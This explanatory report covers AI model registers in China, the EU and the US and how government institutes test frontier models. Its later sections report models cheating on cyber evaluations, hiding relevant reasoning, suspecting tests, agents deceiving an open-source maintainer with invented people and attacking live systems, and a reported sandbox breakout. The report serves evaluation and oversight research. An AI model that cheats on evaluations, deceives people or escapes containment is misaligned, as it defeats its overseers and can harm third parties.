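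Models that run on a phone, such as some of Apple's, must meet extra requirements. The device needs a safety module that screens outputs against a keyword list and keeps logs, and the list must update when the phone is online. The developer has to be able to send fixes to phones already in use.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An assessor could place such help under national security or the catch-all for other illegal content, but the standard includes no test of how capable a model is at either task. AISI could still find a model dangerous after it had passed every check in the table. The Chinese filing test mostly covers what a model will show the public, so a good result is weak evidence about the dangers that AISI and CAISSI study.

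CSET's editors also doubt that the regulator can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

### What China's register leaves out

Qian found that the register tracks families of models and rarely their versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry under the name DeepSeek, although the company released them separately and they work quite differently. Under GB/T 45654 a company must repeat its own safety assessment after an important update, but this doesn't produce a new public entry. The register sometimes tracks hardware more closely. Yicai's *Apple智能”生成式人工智能服务新增苹果平板、笔记本电脑两类场景，已完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple completed a further filing in November 2026 to extend its service from phones to tablets and laptops.

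Internal company tools, military systems and products sold only abroad do not appear in the register, because its purpose is to watch over public discussion inside China.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much AI China is developing. According to Qian, dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Some of the entries probably exist because of these payments. Local governments quote the number of filed models as a sign of their success.

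### The European Union's database and its separate list of the largest models

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties, one based on what people use a system for and the other on how much computing went into training a model.

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to register "high-risk" systems in a database, which the European Commission runs under Article 71. For this purpose, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's third annex, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams. Before putting the system on the market, the provider enters its own name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. The provider also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system meets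 the Act's requirements.

For most listed uses, the provider makes that declaration after checking its own work. The database includes an outside body's certificate only where the Act requires one, mainly for some biometric systems. The European database can therefore list systems that no outsider has tested, such as a company's hiring tool.

Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems, and the Act forbids them to use one that is not in the database. Anyone can search most of the entries, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and national authorities can read. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. The police have reasons for secrecy, but the restriction prevents the public from looking up some of the systems with the most power over individuals.

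In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices. The amendment kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to abolish. A provider must register a system that has a listed use even if it concludes that the system isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. Without this duty, a company could exempt its own system without any authority knowing that there was a decision to check.

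The postponement made it unclear when registration starts. It applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which define such systems and set out what their providers must do, but the registration duty is in the fifth. Read literally, the law has required providers to register since 2 August 2026. But the article that makes a system high-risk will not apply until December 2027, so providers may have nothing to register yet. This second reading seems more sensible, since it would be odd to make a company declare that it meets requirements that are not yet in force. However, providers cannot be certain that every national authority will agree.

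The duty for the largest general-purpose models is already in force, and the amendment did not postpone it. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate smaller models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing time long before a large training run, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. The AI Office receives the notification, and the Commission must publish a list of these models.

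### The United States: a reporting duty that lasted 15 months

The United States briefly had a similar federal requirement. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the later European threshold. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

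The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

No general federal register has replaced it. The federal testing framework of August 2026 is voluntary, so as of December 2026 a developer that does not take part can release a frontier model without entering it in any federal record. Federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of the AI they use. These inventories are a useful record of government practice but contain little about how the underlying models were built.

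Some states have passed their own reporting laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as the revoked order. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law thus requires developers to give the public or a state agency much of what a register would contain, but it doesn't create a register in which a buyer could look up a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and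 requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

### A proposal for a national register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed design for a register of frontier models. It proposes that each country keep its own register, using definitions shared with other countries, to record models without licensing them. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public, but the government could not refuse the entry because it disliked the model.

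The developer would report the following:

- its own basic details and whether the model is open source
- the model's size, a broad description of its architecture, and its functions
- the computing used in training and later adjustment, and the hardware
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the security measures that protect the model's key components
- the methods and results of any evaluations
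- how the developer monitors the model after release

Developers already have most of this information, and the proposal deliberately adds little else. Each developer would confirm or correct its entry twice a year. Some of the contents would be confidential, because a database describing how companies protect their most valuable models would attract thieves.

Developers that failed to register would face fines set as a percentage of turnover, but McKernon and colleagues have more confidence in a rule for businesses that use frontier models. These businesses would have to check that a model was in the register, and could use only registered models. This would make enforcement much easier, because unregistered developers would lose their customers even if the government did not find every one of them. The EU already applies a version of this rule to public authorities and could extend it to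 private companies.

Registers in other industries show that there are several ways to define an entry and to decide when it is due.

| Register | What one entry covers | When it is due | Does the entry depend on a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device listing | A type of device from one firm | Around the start of sales, then yearly | No, clearance is a separate decision |
| Aircraft registration | One aircraft, by serial number | Before it flies | No, airworthiness is a separate decision |
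| EU chemicals registration (REACH) | One substance from one maker or importer | Before making or importing a tonne a year | The company must supply safety data |
| China's generative AI filing | One service | Before public launch | Yes |
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | A family of models | Before public release | No, but the developer reports its test results |

Medical device listing is closest in spirit to the proposal, because it leaves the decision about safety to a separate procedure. A device on the FDA's list has usually had to meet some other legal requirement as well. The listing system is difficult to copy for frontier models because the United States has no separate procedure for deciding whether they are safe.

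Aircraft registration works well for tracing individual aircraft. The mark on an aircraft's tail leads to its owner, who must report a sale. Each aircraft has its own register entry, separate from the approval of its design, which thousands of aircraft can share. But registering each copy of an AI model would be pointless, because its developer can run a million identical copies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it may not even know who has a copy.

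Chemical registration is the most demanding of the three. REACH covers substances made in or imported into the EU in quantities of at least one tonne a year. It requires companies to produce safety data, including toxicology, with more required as the tonnage rises. Substances of high concern need special authorisation. The AI proposal avoids requiring developers to produce new knowledge about their systems, to keep the burden low. A tonnage limit and a computing threshold both spare small producers, but the tonnage limit remains a more reliable guide to risk over time because a tonne of a given solvent is as dangerous as it was ten years ago. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed computing threshold will gradually let through more capable models.

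### Versions that change every week

A register needs a rule for when a changed product counts as a new one. The FDA's unique device identifier system, which McKernon and colleagues describe, records the models and versions of each device. This works when a manufacturer releases a new version every year or two, but a developer of frontier models may change a model's weights, safety filters or available tools in any given week without changing the product's name.

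McKernon and colleagues propose letting a developer group its models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable member on each measurable dimension. The EU does something similar for its largest models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its provider does to it after the main training run. As a rule of thumb, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

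These rules are practical, but they can miss important changes. If a model is updated weekly and checked every six months, about 26 versions could be released between checks. The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide, because modest further training or better tools can noticeably improve a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, and removing a safety filter needs almost no computing.

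A better rule would probably treat identifying a model and describing it as separate tasks. A developer can automatically calculate a short code, known as a hash, from a file of weights, and the code changes if any of the weights change. The developer could submit a hash for each released version with almost no effort. It would update the full entry when its own tests showed a meaningful gain in a dangerous ability, or when it weakened a safeguard, instead of waiting for a fixed date. An investigator looking into an accident could then find out which version was running. Someone would still have to define a meaningful gain, and a developer has some incentive not to look for one.

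### Models that nobody outside the company can buy

Developers use their newest models inside the company before release, and may never release some of them. An unreleased model can still do harm if someone steals it, or if it behaves dangerously while doing research or writing code for its developer.

China's filing system does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because they are not offered to the public. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues also handles them poorly, since its main duty begins just before public release and its best means of enforcement relies on customers, which an internal model doesn't have. In the EU, the notification duty can begin during training, but the Act is mostly about models that companies place on the European market, and it is less clear what it requires of a developer that keeps a model to itself. The American order of 2023 handled internal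 models best. Its requirements depended on training and on ownership of computing clusters, so they would have applied even if the company never sold anything.

Older registers also show that a government can require registration before anything is sold. REACH applies to making a chemical as well as importing it, although companies can get a temporary exemption for research. The US Federal Select Agent Program goes further and treats laboratories much the same whether or not they have ever sold anything, because the danger comes from possession. A laboratory that holds one of the listed pathogens or toxins has to register, state which ones it has and who has access to them, and explain its security. Officials then inspect it and check the backgrounds of important staff.

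That principle is probably right for the most capable AI models, but it would be harder to enforce than it is for vials in a freezer, which an inspector can count. A company can copy a model in minutes and train one in a data centre on another continent. A government would have to rely heavily on reports from the companies that own the computers, so the reporting duty for large clusters may have been the most useful part of the 2023 order. California's law covers internal models, but the state receives only the developer's own summary of the risk, which goes to an office that mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

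## How does a government centre test a frontier model?

A government can learn from a register that a model exists, but someone has to run the model to find out what it can do. Testing at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISSI (CAISI until October 2026), follows roughly the same steps each time. The developer agrees to provide the model and settles with the testers how much of it they will see. The testers choose tasks, try to get the model to perform as well as it can, score it, and compare the scores with those of other models or of people. They then write a report and tell the developer what they found. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

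### The agreement and the timetable

The American centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre and the companies have since renegotiated them to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI action plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these three agreements cover research as well as tests before release.

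Under one of their terms, a developer may supply a version of its model with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This is particularly useful because the public version of a chatbot will often refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers can learn very little from a refusal about whether it could have helped.

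Testers usually have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and try some well-known attacks, but they can rarely build new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a run that went wrong.

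The drawback of a longer testing period is that the developer may keep changing the model while the testers work. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, which may not be the version on sale.

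### What each level of access lets testers find

Charnock and colleagues sort access into levels, from none at all to full access to a model's internal workings.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale | What an ordinary customer can get from it | Safeguards hide its full ability, and any danger is already public |
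| Black box | Send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with filters off | Many dangerous abilities and some ways round the safeguards | Testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts |
| Grey box | See the probabilities behind each word and some internal signals, and train the model further on their own data | Rare answers, and abilities that refusals conceal | Testers could work out some of the developer's design secrets |
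| White box | Inspect and alter all the model's internal activity, and control how further training changes it | Hidden behaviour that prompts alone would miss | The greatest risk of theft |

Black-box access varies widely. In its most generous form, it includes a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Testers who can also read the model's reasoning can sometimes tell whether it failed at a task or refused to do it.

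Grey-box access helps testers detect dangerous answers that a model rarely gives. Suppose a model would give the correct, dangerous answer to a short question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but a tester with access to the word probabilities can calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear. Further training can also reveal hidden abilities. If a little training makes a model good at something it used to refuse, the model probably had the ability already, and someone who stole the model or a determined customer might bring it out too.

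With white-box access, testers can look for patterns of internal activity that go with lying or honesty, or disturb that activity and see how the model responds. These methods can uncover behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. They also require developers to trust outsiders with valuable property, since someone with enough access might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers a controlled interface, or by having testers work at the company's offices.

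Testers also need information they cannot get by prompting the model. It helps to know what the training data included, which tools the finished product will have, how its filters work, and what the company's own tests found. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge or because the developer's standing instructions forbid an answer, and a tester who has read those instructions can often tell which. At a minimum, a company can give testers an assurance about its internal test results. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's.

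Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and that white-box access suits a model whose release depends on the result. This seems right, but current practice is nearly the reverse. Testers can get complete access to an open-weight model by downloading it, but by then it is too late to stop the release. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access to unreleased models, when a finding could still change the decision to release.

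### Choosing the tasks

Question sets take fewer resources to run than any other test. A computer asks the model hundreds of questions and checks its answers against a key, or a second model marks them using written criteria. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on these tests early in 2026. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced a list of good practices and open questions published by the international network of government institutes. Testers can use a question set to establish what a model knows about a subject such as viruses, but they learn much less from it about what the model can do.

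In agent tasks, the model has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps by itself. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code) and breaking into websites. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4.

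A real intruder has to combine such skills for hours while keeping track of the attack. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses, and measures how far through the attack a model gets. Models can rank differently on ranges than on the expert tasks. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the expert tasks, but in later tests it completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

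Uplift studies test people using the model instead of the model alone. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group may use the model, and the other has only ordinary resources such as a search engine. If the first group does better, the difference is the uplift. For biological weapons, researchers have to substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the consultation on the American draft guidance in November. Uplift studies are probably the most informative tests for judging danger to the public and the hardest to fit into a week, since researchers have to recruit people and give them time to work.

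Safeguard tests use the model as customers will get it, with its filters on. Testers try to get it to help with something forbidden, for example by disguising the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. They record whether they succeed, how much effort it takes, and whether one trick works on many requests. If they can see the filters' responses separately from the model's, they can also identify which layer of defence failed. In the same week, a centre may also test a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it is capable of.

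### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers prompted it badly, gave it poor tools or stopped it too early. Testers use a process called elicitation to rule out these testing problems. They switch off safeguards, rewrite prompts, and supply software that helps the model plan and keep notes. They also let it run for longer and try many times. If they do too little of this, they may report that a model is safe when a more patient attacker might get it to do something dangerous.

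There is no natural point to stop a test. The standard limit on The Last Ones is 100 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), but some models might get further with more. Using the same limit for every model at least makes comparisons fairer.

Scoring is simple when the task has a clear end. In many cyber tasks, the testers hide a string of characters, known as a flag, in the target system, and software checks whether the model has found it. For longer tasks, they count the steps completed and average over several attempts. This raises two further measurement questions: how many attempts are enough, and whether a second laboratory would get the same score.

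A score means little without a comparison. Testers can pay experts to attempt the same tasks, or estimate how long an expert would need, which is about 20 hours for The Last Ones. The estimate gives some idea of the difficulty but is less informative than a trial in which experts and models are tested on the same network under the same rules.

### Kimi K3, a worked example

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, and updated it on 12 August. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and NIST calls the results preliminary.

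Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The milestones for each attack are, in order, crashing the program, reading and writing its memory at will, taking control of what it does next, and running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests as of June, scored 24%.

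Kimi K3's 32% must have come from the lower rungs, because it did not reach the top rung in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average. The top rung matters in practice because an attacker who can run code on someone's computer can hijack it, while one who can only crash the browser is mostly a nuisance.

The other test was The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten.

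The charts in the assessment show 95% confidence intervals as bars, which are wide when there are few attempts. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval of about 0.3% to 45% for the true success rate. AISI and CAISI also combine results from many tasks into one cyber score, using a method inspired by item response theory, which educational testers use to account for the difficulty of each question. A 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. Kimi K3's combined score has a wider interval than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

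The testers conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They are cautious about claiming more, because success in The Last Ones is weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended company. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately included a route to the end.

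AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards disabled, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The charts show that Kimi K3 is less capable than the American models, but the gap is probably smaller for a criminal without special access, who may find Kimi K3 more useful for some requests.

### The report and the developer's copy

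Kimi K3 was already public when the assessment came out. With an unreleased model, the developer normally sees the findings first, and the public may get only a summary in the company's own launch documents. Testers have good reason to keep some details from the public, such as a working method for getting round a model's filters or a transcript about a particular pathogen, which would help people who want to cause harm. But the developer needs those details, because it cannot fix a weakness from a general description.

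Secrecy can also go well beyond what safety requires. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on certain systems, according to ABC News. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability that month, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Outsiders will see even less of any classified benchmarking done under that framework.

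### NIST's tests on unpublished data

Developers train models on much of the internet, so the training data may include a published test and its answers. A model can then score well by reproducing those answers. In July 2026 NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the older division that works alongside the AI centre, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme to avoid this problem.

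Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them in a sealed environment so that no developer can train on the test. The first three tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme started with results from a single model. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks and datasets, and to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty.

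AITE tests how useful a model is. A hospital or laboratory might use the leaderboard to choose a model, and a company whose model does badly loses some publicity. Taking part is voluntary, and developers have good reason to submit their best work. In a test for danger, a high score counts against the developer, and the testers have to allow for an attacker who will spend weeks getting round the safeguards. A model could rank first in AITE at reading medical images, and testers would still not know whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Keeping test data sealed, as AITE does, would still be valuable in tests for danger, where leaked answers are just as much of a problem.

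### Models that cheat

Keeping the answers secret is not enough when the model has tools, because it may use them to search for the answers. In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how five models behaved on its cyber tasks without being prompted to cheat. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. The study counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it either breaks those rules or falls outside the task. An action can count as cheating even if the model did not mean to deceive anyone.

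Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model made 475 runs. A second AI model read the full record of reasoning and actions in each run and flagged cheating. AISI's researchers adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found by hand to see how many it missed. It still misses some, so the reported cheating rates are minimums.

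| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks how a developer trains its model matters more than how capable it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the OpenAI models mostly cheated by searching the internet or attacking systems other than the target, while the Claude models tended to get round the restrictions of their test environment.

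Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

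Cheating threatens validity, meaning that the score may no longer measure what the testers think it does. If a model finds a published solution to a hacking task, its success is evidence of skill at searching rather than hacking. However, the table counts all attempts to cheat, including the many that fail. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated their figures. A one-week test barely leaves time for this reading. Cheating also badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

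CAISI searched its old test records for successful cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report finding it in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and at least 4.8% of runs on one of the centre's internal tests. Models in the internal test were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring software counted this as a success. The test was partly at fault, and Hamin and Edelman recommend that designers close such loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt, agree which tools every model may use, and have both AI tools and human readers search the transcripts.

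### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and their reasoning sometimes includes this suspicion. A model might then behave better than it would with a real customer. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Ability tests may also be unreliable if a model deliberately underperforms, or decides that the exercise is not real and the rules do not matter.

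Testers respond by making scenarios more realistic, with ordinary file names, plausible messages and the clutter of a working computer. They also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion and compare how it behaves when it voices suspicion and when it doesn't. The cheating study gives some reason to doubt this reliance on written reasoning, because models often act without writing down any relevant reasoning. White-box access lets testers look for suspicion inside the model, which is one of the better arguments for developers to grant it. None of these methods can yet guarantee that a model behaves the same way when it believes nobody is checking.

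### When a test reaches the outside world

Unlike a blood-pressure monitor on a test bench, an AI agent with hacking tools, an internet connection and its safeguards off can harm people far from the test site. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to The Decoder, they were trying to get the solution to a benchmark.

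AISI had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, and edited its earlier messages when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases little more than human vigilance prevented it.

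AISI had deliberately given all the agents internet access, so none of them escaped from its test environment in this incident. Its staff wanted to know what a capable attacker, who would also have internet access, could do. They had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agents wrongly believed the task had no permitted solution. There was a similar mistake in the cheating study, where a model given an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI still cannot tell to what extent the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of the exercise.

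The agents' activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that every task has a permitted solution. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Containment will need the same attention as internet access. In August Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government cyber-testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Tighter controls make a test less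 like a real attack, so testers will have to decide each time how much realism is safe.

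## Can AI systems be measured the way length or temperature is measured?

AISI and its American counterpart publish test scores with confidence intervals, much as a metrology institute states the uncertainty of a gauge. The gauge's figure depends on a chain of definitions, references and comparisons that metrologists took more than a century to build. AI testers have only parts of such a chain, and some of the missing parts may be impossible to copy.

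### How a thermometer reading becomes trustworthy

Suppose a clinic must keep vaccines between 2 and 8 °C, and the thermometer in its fridge reads 7.6 °C. Before relying on that figure, the clinic needs to know where it comes from.

Metrologists begin by defining the quantity. Since 2019 they have based the unit of temperature, the kelvin, on a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. They also need a reference that laboratories can use, such as a sealed glass cell in which ice, water and water vapour coexist at 0.01 °C. A chain of calibrations links a clinic's thermometer to such references at a national institute. Metrologists call this traceability, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that it includes an uncertainty for each stage.

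Every link adds uncertainty. If the clinic's certificate states ±0.5 °C at 95% confidence, the true temperature could be 8.1 °C, and a careful clinic would set the fridge colder.

National institutes also measure the same objects and compare their results, which can reveal errors that a laboratory wouldn't find by repeating its own work. Repetition reduces random error but not bias. If a thermometer reads half a degree low, repeating the measurement won't correct it.

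The National Physical Laboratory believes that metrologists can extend this kind of tracing to the data and algorithms in an AI system. But according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision.

### A score without a unit

Unlike a degree of temperature, a percentage point on a hacking test has no fixed size. A model that improves from 60% to 61% may have solved one more easy task, or one that no earlier model had solved. Nor can a score on one test be converted into a score on another. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran two models on two public sets of hacking challenges. The choice of set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied, including the choice of model.

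The combined cyber score in the assessment of Kimi K3 partly solves this problem, because equal steps on its scale mean equal changes in the odds of success. But such a scale depends on the tasks and models testers use to build it, so a different set could give the same model a different score.

Thermometry once had a similar difficulty. Eighteenth-century makers marked the same fixed points on thermometers filled with different liquids, and found that the readings disagreed between those points. Nobody could tell which liquid gave the right reading until physicists had a theory of temperature that didn't depend on any of them. No such theory exists for cyber skill. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales people choose.

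Hardness may be a better comparison for AI measurement than temperature. In a Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into a piece of metal with a set force, and the depth of the dent gives the hardness number. The number has no meaning apart from this procedure. Engineers can still rely on it, because laboratories trace the force and the depth to national standards and check their machines on metal blocks of known hardness. An AI score could work the same way if testers first agreed on a procedure and then always reported the score with its conditions, for example as 60% on a particular version of a test, with a particular set of tools and a limit of 100 million tokens.

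### Does the test measure what its name says?

A procedure can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Testers call this a problem of construct validity. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they start, and to explain why their tasks represent it. It also warns that automatic marking can push testers towards tasks that are easy for a machine to mark.

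A safety score can partly measure incompetence. Seah and colleagues tested in nine languages whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. In some tasks, an innocent user asked for help, but an attacker had hidden a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. Both models tested appeared safer on these tasks in Farsi than in English. In Farsi, however, they failed more often to operate their tools and left more of the harmful tasks half finished, and the Canadian team that studied the transcripts suspected that they were simply worse at following the hidden instructions. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

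Difficulty labels can mislead too. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises AI 800-3, a February 2026 report that analyses the results of 22 models on three public tests. On one of these, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a model that correctly answers an "expert" question hasn't necessarily shown more ability than one that correctly answers an "undergraduate" question.

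NIST's voluntary draft guidance on question sets, AI 800-2, has three parts, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance, completed in July 2026, still cites that draft. In August NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own needs. A hospital would probably learn more from a test designed around its own work, but if every hospital designs its own, nobody will be able to compare the results.

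### References that wear out

A laboratory can use the same water cell for years without affecting the next calibration. Test questions don't last as long because, once public, they can end up in a model's training data. The network's guidance therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. This conflicts with the principle that other people should be able to repeat a measurement. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but leave open how much to share. The Canadian institute has since proposed that evaluators explain their purpose and methods in full while withholding dangerous datasets and ways to get round safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

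Calibration is harder still to copy. The nearest thing in the guidance is a check before the main test, when the evaluator runs a few questions and compares the results with scores published by the developer or others. This can reveal that a hosting company is running the model with less precise numbers to save money, or has set it up wrongly. It is weak calibration, though, because the reference score may come from the company under test. A better reference would be a frozen open-weight model that several laboratories had tested and agreed a score for. The standard reference datasets in China's metrology guideline might also help.

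### What a score of 120 out of 200 shows

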